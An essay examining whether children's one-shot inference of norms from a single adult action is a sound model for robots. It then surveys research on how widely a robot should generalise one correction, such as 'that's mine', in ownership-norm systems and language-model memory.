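# Limits of children as a model for robots that learn norms from a single demonstration

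## How three-year-olds make a rule out of one action, and what robot designers take from it

Norm learning is how a newcomer to a community works out what its members expect of one another. The newcomer may be a child, a migrant, a new employee or, in recent research, a machine. By about the age of three, children follow many of the rules of the people around them and correct others who break them. In some experiments, they have corrected others after watching an adult do something only once. Engineers who want robots to work in homes, hospitals and streets cannot list every rule of every household in advance, and a robot that needed hundreds of examples of each rule would disrupt people for a long time while it learned. A child who seems to need one example is therefore an appealing model, and researchers who write about norms for machines cite the experiments with children.

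Psychologists agree fairly well on what the children in those experiments did but disagree on why they did it. How much a robot designer can take from the experiments depends on both.

### What a norm is, and how a newcomer can find one

Malle, Bello and Scheutz (2019), in *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, define a norm as an instruction to do or not do something in a given context, provided that enough members of a community follow it and demand that others do too. Queueing for coffee is a norm because people insist that others queue, whereas putting milk in coffee is only a widespread preference because nobody insists on it. According to Malle and colleagues, an agent has grasped a norm when it knows that people both follow the instruction and demand that others do, and it complies when it acts for that reason. A robot that waits in line only because its route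 planner found no gap has therefore neither grasped the norm nor complied with it.

Every norm has a scope: the people, objects and situations to which it applies. A norm holds for everyone within its scope, but scopes differ enormously, as Schmidt and Rakoczy (2023) point out in *Children's Acquisition and Application of Norms*. Handling the ball is normal in handball and an offence in soccer. When Malle and colleagues asked people to name the norms for everyday scenes such as a boardroom or a jogging path, 95% of the norms they named belonged to only one scene. That research was preliminary, and people thinking about a boardroom will tend to name boardroom rules rather than "do not hit anyone". Even so, a learner who assumes that each new rule also holds in the next setting will often overgeneralize, that is, apply the rule beyond its scope.

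A sanction is a response that marks an action as a violation. Sanctions range from a frown to exclusion from the group, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* also includes gossip and physical violence. Malle and colleagues deliberately leave sanctions out of their definition of a norm, because a community might follow a norm so faithfully that nobody ever has to enforce it. A newcomer could not learn such a norm from reprimands.

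One-shot norm learning means inferring a norm from a single demonstration, correction or statement. A false norm is one that the learner infers but the community does not hold. Fast learners run a particular risk of false norms because one example rarely shows whether a norm exists, let alone how widely it applies. Malle and colleagues propose writing a norm as 𝔻(A, C), where A is an action, C is a context and 𝔻 takes a value from 0 (forbidden) through 0.5 (optional) to 1 (required). "Frowned upon" would fall between 0 and 0.5. Around this value they place a confidence interval, which represents how prevalent the norm is in the community. The learner has to estimate both from evidence. One observation may suggest a value, but it leaves the interval very wide.

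Malle and colleagues sort the evidence for norms into four kinds. Explicit instruction, spoken or on a sign, is the most direct, but it is rare and usually leaves the context vague. Other people's behaviour is far more plentiful. For example, a visitor to a cafeteria looks around to see whether customers clear their own dishes. However, behaviour reveals little about prohibitions, since people who respect one do nothing an onlooker could see, and it does not separate norms from shared tastes. On a hot day at the beach, many people stand in line for ice cream and many eat it, but only standing in line follows a norm.

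The consequences of an action help to distinguish a norm from a personal preference. Everybody in a line would rather order at once, so something other than desire must make them wait. Behaviour that benefits other people, such as holding a door, also suggests a norm. The remaining kind of evidence is approval or disapproval. When somebody scolds a person for pushing in, the culprit and every bystander learn the norm, and the sharpness of the scolding indicates how much it matters. Praise is less useful because people seldom praise anyone for following a norm.

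By this account, one silent demonstration provides little evidence. The onlooker sees one person act once, with no sign that others do the same, no visible benefit or drawback, and no reaction from anybody. Developmental psychologists have tested three-year-olds in almost exactly this situation.

### The puppet experiments

Schmidt, Butler and colleagues (2016), in *Young Children See a Single Action and Infer a Social Norm*, ran two experiments, each with 48 three-year-olds from daycare centres in a German city. Each session began with a warm-up in which the child played simple games with an experimenter and a polar-bear hand puppet. The puppet made mistakes, such as trying to fit a disc onto a peg the wrong way round, and the child had a chance to correct them. This showed the children that they were free to interrupt the puppet. In each experiment, the researchers excluded three children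 who never helped or corrected the puppet during the warm-up.

Then the puppet went to sleep. An adult rummaged in her bag, pulled out an object and a tool, laughed at them in surprise, and did something with them as though she had just thought of it. In one of the four tasks, she held a piece of wood level and pushed the object forward with its flat end. After the child had a turn, the puppet woke up, asked for the object and the wood, and pushed the object forward by laying the wood on top of it, with the same or nearly the same result. The experimenters recorded whether the child objected.

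Sixteen children saw each of three versions, which differed in how the adult behaved. In the taught version, she made eye contact, said "Look!" and performed the action. In the intentional version, a stranger who sat writing at a separate table performed the action on purpose and never addressed the child. In the accidental version, the stranger made the same movement by accident, with the same result, and exclaimed "Oops!" Nobody told the children in any version that this was the right way to do it.

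In the first experiment, a child might reasonably have supposed that the tools had a proper use, because some were manufactured and all came out of the adult's own bag. The second experiment used junk instead. An experimenter found objects such as a damaged snail shell, a piece of bark and some crumpled paper on the child's chair and dropped them into a trash bag. Later an adult took them out, looked at them quizzically and improvised a use for them. Even in the taught version, the adult was now only showing the child what one could do with a piece of junk.

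Each child had four trials, and the measure was the number in which the child protested. A trial counted if the child treated the adult's way of acting as the standard by using normative words ("You should not do it this way!"), giving a plain command ("Not like this!"), showing the puppet the adult's action, or telling on the puppet. A bare "No!" did not count. The mean number of trials with protest was as follows.

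| How the adult acted | Experiment 1: tools from a bag | Experiment 2: junk from a trash bag |
|---|---|---|
| Taught | 1.56 | 0.94 |
| Intentional, with the child looking on | 1.13 | 0.81 |
| Accidental | 0.38 | 0.19 |

In both experiments, the children protested more after a deliberate act than after an accident, a statistically significant difference of medium size (p = .022 and p = .025). The adult's movement, its result and the puppet's later behavior were the same in every version, so the children were responding to whether the adult had meant to do it. A habit of correcting the puppet, left over from the warm-up, would have produced equal protest in every version.

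The comparison between taught and intentional acts is weaker. Schmidt and colleagues found no significant difference, but sixteen children per group are too few to establish that teaching adds nothing. In the first experiment, the 95% confidence interval allows an act the child only overheard and glimpsed to draw anywhere from less than a third to 1.75 times the protest that a taught act draws.

Schmidt and colleagues call the children "promiscuous normativists" because they leap from what one person did to what everyone ought to do. The label fits some of the children some of the time. The averages imply protest in roughly 25 of 64 trials for taught acts with tools, and 13 of 64 for intentional acts with junk. The researchers suspect that some children were too shy to protest, and Schmidt and Rakoczy note more generally that a child who does not step in may be shy, indifferent or unaware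 of any norm. The children may therefore have inferred more norms than they enforced, or fewer, since "Not like this!" counted as protest whether or not the child had a rule for everyone in mind.

The norm that children inferred did not exist. There was no right way to push a snail shell with a piece of wood, and the adult gave no hint of one. The speed of the inference is impressive, but the result is not evidence of accuracy, because every child who took the adult's way as binding was wrong. How often such inferences are right depends on the child's surroundings. If most of the odd, deliberate things that adults do in front of a child follow some custom, a child who treats each of them as a custom will usually be right. Schmidt and Rakoczy suggest something of the kind when they describe the tendency as a possible way to acquire a great deal of culture fast. The experiments do not measure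 how often children who infer a norm this way are right.

The children's inference was one-shot in the sense that one example triggered it, but they also had three years of social learning to draw on. They were 36 to 40 months old and had grown up among adults who praised, scolded and explained. Schmidt and colleagues chose this age because three is the youngest at which researchers have found children regularly using normative language about violations.

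The experiments tested the rule's scope only narrowly. The children applied the adult's way of acting to the puppet, with the same objects, in the same room, shortly afterwards. The experiments did not test whether children would extend the rule to a different piece of wood, another room or the following day. Schmidt and colleagues also limit their claim to arbitrary actions that look like ends in themselves, and they accept that children cannot be treating every deliberate act they see as binding.

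An earlier experiment by Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello, *Young children attribute normativity to novel actions without pedagogy or normative language* (2011), had a more cautious result. Three-year-olds inferred a norm when an adult performed an action as if it were familiar, but not when the adult seemed to make it up on the spot. In the 2016 study the adult always improvised, yet some children still protested. The findings do not flatly contradict each other, because the later study compared improvised acts with accidents, and even a modest rate of protest stands out in that comparison. It remains uncertain how strongly children tend to infer a norm when nothing in the adult's manner suggests a custom.

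### A special psychology of norms, or ordinary learning

Tomasello, Schmidt and their collaborators explain the protest by a norm psychology that humans have and other primates lack. In *The Early Ontogeny of Social Norms*, Rakoczy and Schmidt (2013) describe it as a stance towards other people in which children see an action as how one does things, and not merely as something this person wants. They find it plausible that the capacity evolved because shared norms keep groups coordinated and cooperative. In *Young Children Enforce Social Norms* (2012), Schmidt and Tomasello add a motive. Selfishness does not easily explain why a child would police other people's conduct, so they attribute the behaviour to the child's growing identification with its cultural group and a wish to preserve the group's ways.

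Children protest selectively, which supports this view. Three-year-olds who know a game protest when a puppet joins in and breaks the rules, but not when the puppet makes the same move while doing something else. They criticise members of their own group more than outsiders for playing a game wrongly, but they object to harm no matter who causes it. In one study that Schmidt and Rakoczy describe, three-year-olds enforced a new game rule if everyone involved had agreed to it, but not if only 90% had. A child who merely disliked novelty would be unlikely to make these distinctions. Schmidt and Rakoczy think the same outlook may underlie overimitation, in which children copy actions that visibly do nothing to achieve the goal.

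Heyes (2024), in *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, doubts that any of this requires a special inherited mechanism. She argues mainly against Sripada and Stich's (2006) theory that humans inherit one mechanism that detects norms and infers their content, and another that stores norms and motivates people to comply with them and punish violations. Heyes proposes instead that young children need only the kinds of learning that humans share with many other animals. In her account, children later develop explicit thought about what one ought to do through conversation and interaction with other people.

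In Heyes's account of the puppet, the child has learned that copying an adult who acts without hesitation tends to bring approval. The adult's movement is familiar because the child has just seen it, so the puppet's different movement is a surprise. The surprise is mildly unpleasant, and the child also expects to miss out on a good feeling it had anticipated. It becomes unfriendly towards the puppet and uses words, such as "no" and "must", that have changed other people's behaviour before. None of these steps requires the child to have a rule in mind. Heyes adds that the children had no evidence that the adult's action was either common or approved. If they really were voicing norms, she writes, their normativity was "perverted" rather than promiscuous.

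The accidental version does not refute Heyes's account, but it makes the account depend on children's history of reward. Children in that group had seen the same movement just as recently, so if familiarity alone explained the protests, they would have protested as much as the others, but they hardly protested. To explain the difference, Heyes needs children to have learned that copying people who act on purpose is rewarded and copying people who fumble is not. It is quite possible that they learn this in three years, but then most of the explanation lies in their earlier experience rather than in the single demonstration.

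Heyes suggests experiments that could show whether children's protests come from general learning or explicit norms. Researchers could make the puppet's movement as familiar to the child as the adult's, or reward children beforehand for doing the opposite of what an adult does. If general learning drives the protests, they should fade as the puppet's movement becomes familiar, and they should reverse after the reward training, so that children scold the puppet for copying the adult. If children are applying explicit norms, neither change should affect their protests much. Nobody had run these tests when Heyes wrote her article, and she offered her reading as a hypothesis.

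Her broader evidence is that people of all ages blur what others do with what others should do. A mechanism dedicated to norms ought to keep the two apart. Children between 4 and 13 who hear that a group listens to a certain kind of music disapprove of a member who listens to something else, and some say it is not allowed. Adults in 30 European countries rate a questionable act as more justifiable the more common they think it is. In brain studies, people use the same dopamine-dependent process to learn which option a group prefers and which of two boxes gives a reward. This evidence makes a dedicated norm mechanism less plausible, though none of it directly tests the puppet experiments.

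The camps are closer than their labels suggest. Schmidt and Rakoczy place most theories, including those built on children's ability to share goals with a partner, between two extremes. One is an innate module, which they do not defend, and the other is the view that norm learning is only the learning of social statistics. They put Heyes near the statistical end, but only for early childhood. They concede that many of the theories are too vague to yield rival predictions, and they would like opponents to agree on decisive experiments in advance. In *A pluralistic framework for the psychology of norms*, philosophers at Purdue University and York University go further and question whether one mechanism has to account for everything people call normative behaviour.

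If Tomasello and Schmidt are right, robot designers who want to copy children would have to build in a particular way of seeing other people's actions and a wish to belong to the group. They would instead need to copy a child's upbringing if Heyes is right, giving the robot a very large number of encounters in which people react to what it does. In 2013, Rakoczy and Schmidt listed the central step, how a child gets from one observed action to a general norm, as an open question. Ten years later, Schmidt and Rakoczy still described the foundations of these capacities as poorly understood.

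### Enforcement in eight societies

These findings might hold only for the children psychologists usually study. Earlier work on how children enforce arbitrary rules had tested only children from middle-class families in Europe and North America. In *Children across societies enforce conventional norms but in culturally variable ways*, Kanngiesser, Schäfer and colleagues (2022) tested 376 children aged 5 to 8 in eight societies. Three groups lived in cities (La Plata in Argentina, Leipzig in Germany and Pune in India). The other five were rural: the Hai||om of Namibia, the Kikuyu and the Samburu of Kenya, the Quechua of Bolivia and the Wichí of Argentina.

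The children learned a new sorting game from a video in which a native speaker explained how one plays it. Half learned to sort by shape and half by colour. Each observer then watched one player who had learned the same rule and, separately, one who had learned the other rule and so appeared to be cheating. Observers intervened about three and a half times as often when the player used the other rule (95% interval 2.3 to 5.4). The estimated rate rose in every society, though in Leipzig the intervals for the two cases overlapped. Children from the Hai||om, recently settled hunter-gatherers, enforced the rules most and the Leipzig children least, although the researchers had expected city children to enforce them most and the Hai||om least or not at all.

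The study makes it hard to dismiss children's rule enforcement as a Western habit. It does not show that children everywhere learn norms from a single demonstration, because these children were older, received an explicit instruction and practised the game before anyone broke the rule. Nobody has yet shown with the trash-bag procedure that Samburu or Quechua three-year-olds infer a rule from one action, as German three-year-olds do.

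Children varied more in how they sanctioned others than in whether they did. Children in all five rural groups used commands such as "Don't do it" far more than appeals to the rule, while city children used both about equally. Hai||om children relied mostly on actions, gestures and expressions rather than words. A machine that learned norms from spoken reprimands alone would miss much of what those children conveyed. Sanctions also had limited effect, as only 20 of the 188 players switched to the observer's rule.

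### What robot designers take from the children

Drawing on this research, Malle and colleagues note that children as young as two or three infer norms from other people's behaviour. They want artificial agents to use all four kinds of evidence, as people do. But they do not conclude that a robot should simply watch and learn, for reasons that emerged when they tried to match each kind of evidence to a machine learning method.

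One such method is inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program observes behaviour and infers the goals or rewards that would explain it. Malle and colleagues object that it cannot distinguish acts that serve the individual from acts that serve the community, or norms for everyone from norms for some. In a classroom where thirty pupils are sitting and one adult is walking about, a robot using this method would classify the teacher as breaking the rules. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and adjusts to reward and punishment, so a robot would be experimenting on the people around it. Learning from sanctions requires somebody to break the rule first, and reprimands are rarest in orderly communities, where one would most like to train a robot.

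Malle and colleagues also objected in 2019 that most of these methods produced behaviour without representing a norm, so the machine could not explain what it had learned. Language models can now put a rule into words, which removes part of that objection. The children in the trash-bag study could do this too, but stating a rule does not make it a norm of the community.

They recommend that designers give the robot a starting set of norms for its role, which the robot would then add to and update through instruction, observation and asking for advice. They expect the people around the robot to teach it, as people teach children, and to make up for the few who teach badly.

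An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute on AI in democracies takes a different approach to a similar goal. It argues that AI agents should read norms from the situation they are in and not rely only on values fixed in training. This requires normative competence, which is the ability to detect sanctions, attribute them to the behaviour that caused them, and adjust. Sanctions include mockery, criticism and exclusion. The theory deliberately assumes nothing specifically human about the agents, only that each pursues its own interests and avoids what others punish. A normatively competent agent would have learned nothing at the table with the snail shell, because nobody there sanctioned anything before the children did. It would have been right not to invent a norm, but it would also have missed one if there had been one.

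People who hold up children as a model for robots may be making either of two claims. The more modest is that children prove a norm can be learned from a single demonstration, so a designer may reasonably look for a machine that can do the same. This claim does not depend on how the child learns, so the disagreement between Heyes and Schmidt does not affect it. It does depend on the child having learned a norm that exists, and the trash-bag experiment is the wrong evidence for that. Studies of invented games are better evidence, because the games had a rule and the children enforced it correctly. In most of these studies, though, an adult said outright that this was how the game went, so the children had an instruction as well as a demonstration. The experiments therefore support the claim for a clearly marked example and a learner with three years of upbringing. For an unmarked example,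 they show only that a child can infer a norm, not that the child can tell whether there is one.

The more ambitious claim, the blueprint claim, is that children show how to build one-shot norm learning. On this view, a designer should give the robot a child's readiness to treat deliberate acts as rules and leave the rest to experience. This requires knowing what in the child makes such learning possible, which psychologists have not settled. The robot must also be like the child in whatever the method relies on. That could include a body similar to the demonstrator's, a wish to belong, people nearby who respond usefully to mistakes, and the capacity to drop a rule that turns out to be wrong. The method may also depend on most childhood errors doing little harm, as when a three-year-old scolds a puppet over a snail shell and misleads nobody outside the room.

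## A robot is told "that's mine": how wide a rule one correction supports

Unlike the three-year-olds with the snail shell, a robot that a person tells to stop learns that somebody objects to the action, but it does not learn how far the objection extends. A robot that hears "that's mine" while holding a red block could conclude that it must leave alone this block, this person's blocks, anybody's blocks or anything red.

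Tan, Brawer and Scassellati (2018), in *That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots*, built an early system for learning ownership norms from such remarks and ran it on Baxter, a two-armed robot. In their video, a user asks Baxter to clear a workspace. It is about to throw away a red object when the user says, "No Baxter, that's mine!" From this, the robot extracts both a rule against throwing away that particular object and a claim about who owns it. It finishes the job without touching the other red objects, which it correctly predicts are also the user's. When a second person asks it to throw away one of the first user's objects, it refuses and apologises. The second person then claims the object as exclusively theirs, and the robot accepts this and throws it away.

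### How the system writes and edits its rules

The system stores each norm as a forbidden action plus the conditions under which the ban applies. For example, `forbid trash if ownedBy any` means the robot must not throw away anything that belongs to somebody. Conditions can refer to an object's owner, colour or location. The system stores only bans as general rules and treats every other action as allowed. Nichols argues in *Rational rules* that people learn a similar principle, that they may do whatever no rule prohibits.

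A robot is rarely certain who owns what, so its rules yield probabilities. If it is 75% sure that a wallet has an owner, it is 75% sure that it must not throw the wallet away, and it follows that rule if the probability exceeds a threshold the user sets. For objects that nobody has claimed, it guesses the owner from position, colour and how recently each person handled them.

The system handles an instruction about one object differently from a general rule. When someone forbids an action on one object, the system starts with a rule that forbids the action on every object. It then adds conditions, searching for a version that still covers this object but covers as few allowed objects as possible. When someone allows an action that a stored rule forbids, the system searches for a narrow exception and adds it to the rule, unless the exception would remove too many correct bans.

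When someone states a rule outright, the system adopts it, narrowing it where it conflicts with earlier permissions but never widening it. Tan and colleagues justify this with the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims of conversation, which concern how much speakers say and how relevant it is. Someone who says "Don't touch my stuff!" may leave the condition "while I'm using it" unstated, but almost never means that the robot should leave everybody's stuff alone.

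This procedure cannot determine how widely a first ban on a single object applies. Until the robot has a record of something it may do, no candidate rule wrongly covers an allowed object, so a ban on one block and a ban on all blocks score equally well. In the video, the user narrowed the choice by giving a reason, whereas a bare "No!" would have left both rules possible.

Sometimes a ban also contradicts what the robot believes. Suppose it knows not to throw away anything with an owner, and someone stops it from throwing away a block it believes is unowned. Either the block has an owner, or there is another rule. Tan and colleagues write that the system would ideally start with a probability for every possible rule and weigh both explanations together. They had no principled way to choose those starting probabilities, so they used a cut-off. If more than 10% of the instructions conflict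 with the current rules, the system looks for new rules. Otherwise it keeps its rules and revises its belief about ownership.

### What the robot learned from twenty blocks

Tan and colleagues measured how well a robot learned rules in a simulated workspace with 20 coloured blocks. Three people owned five blocks each, and five blocks had no owner. The rules banned throwing away any owned block, picking up one particular person's blocks, and collecting red blocks. The robot was told only whether it could perform each action on particular blocks, and had to infer the rules.

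The table gives two scores for the rules it arrived at, averaged over 100 trials. Accuracy is the share of permissions that the rules predict correctly. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of predicted bans that are real with the share of real bans that the rules predict. In the right-hand column, the robot was only 40% to 80% sure who owned what. (The paper's text puts the middle condition at three quarters of the blocks, but its table has half.)

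| Blocks for which the robot knew the permissions | Owners known: accuracy / F1 | Owners uncertain: accuracy / F1 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.995 / 0.995 | 0.889 / 0.840 |
| Half | 0.945 / 0.875 | 0.842 / 0.724 |
| A quarter | 0.787 / 0.523 | 0.761 / 0.519 |
| No learning, everything allowed | 0.583 / 0.000 | 0.583 / 0.000 |

With only five blocks to learn from, the robot's accuracy was 0.787, which is less impressive given that a robot that forbids nothing would score 0.583. F1 fell by almost half. Tan and colleagues read through the rules and found that those learned from few examples, or when ownership was uncertain, tended to mean something quite different from the real ones, because many rules fit the same few examples. Their remedy is for the user to state the right rule, so a human still has to decide how widely it applies.

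In another test, the robot had to collect or throw away every block except where a rule forbade it. After each mistake, it was told whether the action was allowed and, where it mattered, who owned the block. When collecting, it made 6.30 mistakes on average, compared with 8.75 for a robot that assumes everything is allowed. When throwing blocks away, it made 6.32, compared with 15. The difference was probably larger for throwing away because that ban covered 15 of the 20 blocks, so a few corrections taught the robot most of what it needed to know.

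These figures show that the system learns quickly from a handful of examples, but the only evidence of what it does after a single reprimand is the video. Every red object in the video belonged to the user. A guess based on colour would have failed in the simulations, where the researchers assigned colours at random.

### Why one block cannot settle the scope

A small calculation illustrates how much the rule a robot infers depends on things the correction leaves out. It uses the 20 blocks from Tan and colleagues but is not one of their results. The robot considers four rules, which forbid touching one particular block, all five blocks belonging to that block's owner, all 15 owned blocks, or all 20 blocks. Before any correction, it gives these rules probabilities of 0.1, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1. These starting probabilities, called a prior, are assumptions.

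Suppose first that a teacher picks a block at random from those the true rule forbids, points at it and says "No!" The teacher was certain to pick this block if the rule covers only that one, but had a one in 20 chance of picking it if the rule covers all 20. The robot multiplies each prior by the corresponding chance (1, 1/5, 1/15 or 1/20), which gives 0.1, 0.08, 0.027 and 0.005. It then rescales the results to add up to 1.

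| What the rule forbids touching | Blocks covered | Prior | Teacher picks one block | Teacher picks a second block of the same owner | Robot stumbles on one block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| This block | 1 | 0.10 | 0.47 | 0 | 0.10 |
| This owner's blocks | 5 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.89 | 0.40 |
| All owned blocks | 15 | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| All blocks | 20 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.10 |

After one example, every rule has a probability below one half. A second example from the same owner leaves little doubt that the ban covers that owner's blocks. It eliminates the rule about a single block, and if the ban covered all owned blocks, the teacher would pick the same owner again only one time in three.

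Household robots rarely have such a teacher. Usually the robot reaches for something while working, and a person reacts. The robot has chosen the example itself, and every rule that covers the block predicts the same "No!", so one correction leaves the prior unchanged. A second correction, on another of the same owner's blocks, eliminates only the single-block rule. The rules about this owner and about all owners remain equally probable, at 0.44 each.

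To decide between the rules, the robot has to touch somebody else's block. If nobody objects, only the rule about this owner still fits the evidence, provided that silence means permission and not that nobody was looking. In Tan and colleagues' task test, the simulated instructor corrected every mistake, so the robot could treat silence as approval. People at home are less attentive. A robot would make a different error if it treated examples it came across by accident as though a teacher had chosen them, because it would become too confident in narrow rules.

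### How adults and children judge scope

When a teacher chooses the examples, narrow rules that fit them have an advantage over broader ones, which is called the size principle. Psychologists first used it to explain how children learn words. A child who hears a new word only for spaniels has reason to think it means "spaniel" and not "dog". Nichols, Kumar and colleagues extended the principle to rules in *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*. People tend to read a moral rule as forbidding them to cause a bad outcome, but not to let it happen. The size principle favours that reading if every violation they hear about is something a person did rather than allowed, because the narrower rule covers all the cases.

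According to Ayars and Nichols (2017), in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, participants in the earlier experiments reached this reading after a single violation in which somebody deliberately caused the outcome. One example is weak evidence by the arithmetic above, so the participants must have relied heavily on what they expected beforehand. Ayars and Nichols suggest that this expectation is learned rather than innate. Most of the rules people have met forbid actions, so they expect the next one to as well.

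Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023), in *Rational learners and parochial norms*, tested how people judge which members of a community a rule applies to. They showed 480 adults an island of about 100 people from two invented groups, the Hibbles and the Glerks. About a third of each group wore a ribbon. A video then picked out four ribbon-wearers, all from one group, and labelled each "against the rule". When that group made up 20% of the island, adults applied the rule to a ribbon-wearer from the other group 28% of the time. This rose to 39% when the group made up half the island and 48% when it made up 80%. Four violators in a row from a small minority would be surprising if the rule applied to everybody, and the adults were sensitive to this coincidence, as the size principle describes.

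Children acquired this sensitivity late. Partington and colleagues gave 120 children between 5 and 8 the same task with the 20% and 80% groups. The 7- and 8-year-olds applied the rule to everyone, including a visitor from elsewhere, in 24% of trials with the 20% group and 55% with the 80% group. For the 5- and 6-year-olds, the figures were 62% and 58%, so group size made no clear difference to their judgments. Their wording of the rule, however, was somewhat sensitive to group size.

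Both adults and children applied the rule more widely than a learner would if it started with no preference between a rule for one group and a rule for everyone. For the 20% group, such a learner would put the probability of a rule for everyone at about 0.001, but adults applied the rule to the other group 28% of the time and children 52%. A learner needs some preference for wide rules, because the size principle always favours the narrowest rule that fits. With equal priors for the four rules about blocks, one example from a teacher would give the single-block rule a probability of 0.76, and the robot would learn almost nothing about any other block. Partington and colleagues suggest that people may expect norms to apply broadly until they learn otherwise.

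The experiment showed children four violations instead of one, with an experimenter pointing at each, and the 5- and 6-year-olds still mostly treated a rule about one group as a rule for everyone. This result gives little reason to make a robot learn as they do. Reading rules this broadly may work well for children if most of the rules adults explain to them apply to everyone. A robot in a house with several owners would need someone to give it a different expectation.

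### Where a robot gets its prior

Some designers program the robot with a fixed scope for each rule. In *What am I allowed to do here?*, Ayub and Wagner (2020) took Pepper, a humanoid robot, through ten rooms on a university campus, where it asked a human partner yes-or-no questions, such as whether it could talk loudly there. One answer was enough to set the rule for that category of room, so after one "no" in a bathroom, Pepper treated the action as forbidden in all bathrooms, with no uncertainty. Only later answers could loosen the rule. Malle and colleagues would instead have left a wide confidence interval after one observation.

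In *CRAFT*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) give the robot many possible scopes for a correction. In their example, a robot puts a glass of water beside a laptop, near the edge of the table, and the person says, "Not there." The person might be objecting to the laptop being close or to the edge being close. If somebody then moves the laptop to the middle of the table, the original spot becomes acceptable under the laptop rule but not under the edge rule. The researchers wrote by hand a grammar that generates about 1,800 rules per site, based on features such as colour, distance and whether a spot is occupied. They also chose the prior and balanced it across five families of rules.

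After each verdict, their system multiplies a rule's weight by 0.95 if the rule predicted the verdict and by 0.05 if it did not, regardless of how many cases the rule covers. This suits a robot that chose its own action. It also means the laptop rule and the edge rule would gain equally from "Not there", so the choice between them would still depend on the prior.

Designers who use a language model can write their prior as an instruction. *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (2026) prompts a model to turn a conversation with a user into rules for a household robot, and gives "Always serve drinks cold, never hot" as an example. A model that follows this pattern will tend to leave out conditions, such as an exception for a guest who asks for tea. The prompt in *An Agentic Framework for Proactive Robots with Procedural Assistance Memory* (2026) encourages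 broad rules more strongly. It instructs the model to add a rule by default when a person moves something that the robot could have moved. If a person does a job that a stored rule assigns to the robot, the model should usually conclude that the rule's trigger was too strict. So if someone puts away their own cup because they like to, the robot would become more likely to take it in the future.

A language model can also supply the prior from its training. Researchers at MIT and New York University take this approach in *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026). When a user says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", their system adds the laptop to the things the robot should avoid, extends this to all electronics, and drops features of the task that no longer seem relevant. In simulated navigation tasks where the robot had to extend a correction in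 this way, a rival method that could only add features scored 0.59 on a scale from 0 (worst possible behaviour) to 1 (best).

Tan's robot, by contrast, never widens a rule that a person states. Each policy suits its own kind of rule. Coffee damages phones as well as laptops, so the reason for that correction applies to other devices. "That's mine" also gives a reason, but it supports a rule about one owner's things and a rule about everyone's equally well. A robot that widened both corrections in the same way would refuse to clear away anything that anyone owned, even if the owner wanted it cleared away.

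In *Who Owns That?*, Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared language models' assumptions about ownership with people's. They asked 108 people in China and 24 configurations of language models to divide 100 points among rival claimants in 42 stories. On average, the models' answers resembled people's about as closely as people's resembled one another's (0.698 against 0.700, where 1 means identical). The models' answers resembled one another's much more closely (0.829), so they did not reproduce the range of human opinion.

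The models also went wrong where people agreed. In one story, somebody uncovers a piece of amber, a wave carries it away, and another person later finds and takes it. The typical human answer gave the later finder all 100 points, while some models gave about 40 and others about 70. A robot with such a prior might protect a claim that nobody in the household would recognise.

Watching people can correct some of these assumptions, but only slowly. The robot in *COOL* (2026) infers who owns an object from how people behave around it. It cannot be sure when somebody has borrowed the object or handled it only briefly, and can then report the owner as unknown or the object as shared. *COOL* suggests that the robot may need to ask who the owner is. The robot has been tested in only one office.

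### Corrections that language models keep

Storing corrections already saves people much repetition. In *A Few Words Go a Long Way*, Chen, Jain and colleagues (2026) had a language model write the programs that control a robot arm. When the arm failed, the user said what to change, for example "grasp the cup from the top", and the model turned the remark into a written rule or code for later use. Six participants first taught the robot to stand a cup upright on a table and then had it stand a box upright on a shelf. With no stored corrections, the robot needed 4.67 corrections per trial on average. With the corrections stored from the participant's previous task, it needed 0.83, and three participants did not have to correct it at all.

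The rules in that study were mostly about technique, and the two tasks were alike, so a correction from one was likely to fit the other. The system loads every stored rule into every later task and relies on the model to select the ones that apply. In *CarryOn*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) filter earlier, when preferences are saved. They instruct their robot assistant to save lasting preferences, such as a vegetarian diet, and to keep temporary wishes within the current conversation. These instructions address how long a correction should last but don't specify where it applies.

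Office assistants show what can happen when the contexts differ. In *Why Bother Me Again?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) had language-model agents work for four simulated users over 99 sessions, covering four months of each user's job and private life. Instead of stating their preferences as settings, the users reacted to what the agent did, much as a householder reacts to a robot. These were preferences rather than norms in Malle's sense, but the agent still had to decide how widely each reaction applied.

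Agents that read a memory file in full before acting chose the setting a user wanted 59.2% of the time, compared with 49.6% for agents without any memory. But when a user wanted different things at work and at home, agents with the file got both right in only 14.4% of cases, compared with 21.8% for agents without memory. They carried the preference from one context into the other in 26.9% of cases. For instance, one user had asked in a private conversation to take one task at a time. The agent filed this under a general heading and mostly kept to one task at a time at work, where the user wanted related topics organised together.

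When Li and colleagues told the agents what the user wanted in each context, the agents got both right in 99.5% of cases. *LUDIUS* (2026), a benchmark for robots in everyday situations, found a similar result with household rules. It took 57 cases in which a model had followed a stated rule, such as serving elders before children, and reversed the rule. The models followed the reversed version in 56 of them. A current model can therefore obey an unusual rule when somebody spells it out, but it has much more trouble working out from a reaction where the rule stops.

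Models can misapply a stated preference even when the situation makes its limits fairly plain. In *PairPref*, Lu, Wu and Zhang (2026) gave eight models a user's preference and the same request in two situations, only one of which suited the preference. When the models wrote their own answers, they applied the preference in both situations in 71.0% to 92.0% of pairs and got both answers right in 3.6% to 18.3%. These figures exclude answers that hedged between two options. In one example, the user drank only hand-poured, single-origin coffee but had just enough credit on a wristband for the self-serve urn. Claude Opus 5 advised skipping the urn and getting coffee at another shop later, but it picked the urn when it could choose from four prepared replies.

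One remedy is to store the scope together with the correction. *TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) does this for coding agents. The system records what the user wants, where it applies and any exceptions, and it keeps a correction inactive if its scope remains unclear. In a preliminary test with six models, agents satisfied 55.0% of the preferences that applied when they could read all the stored rules, and 54.0% when they saw only the relevant ones. Rules with an explicit scope and a check on the agent's work raised this to 70.1%. The test counted only preferences that applied, so it did not measure how often agents followed a rule where they should not have.

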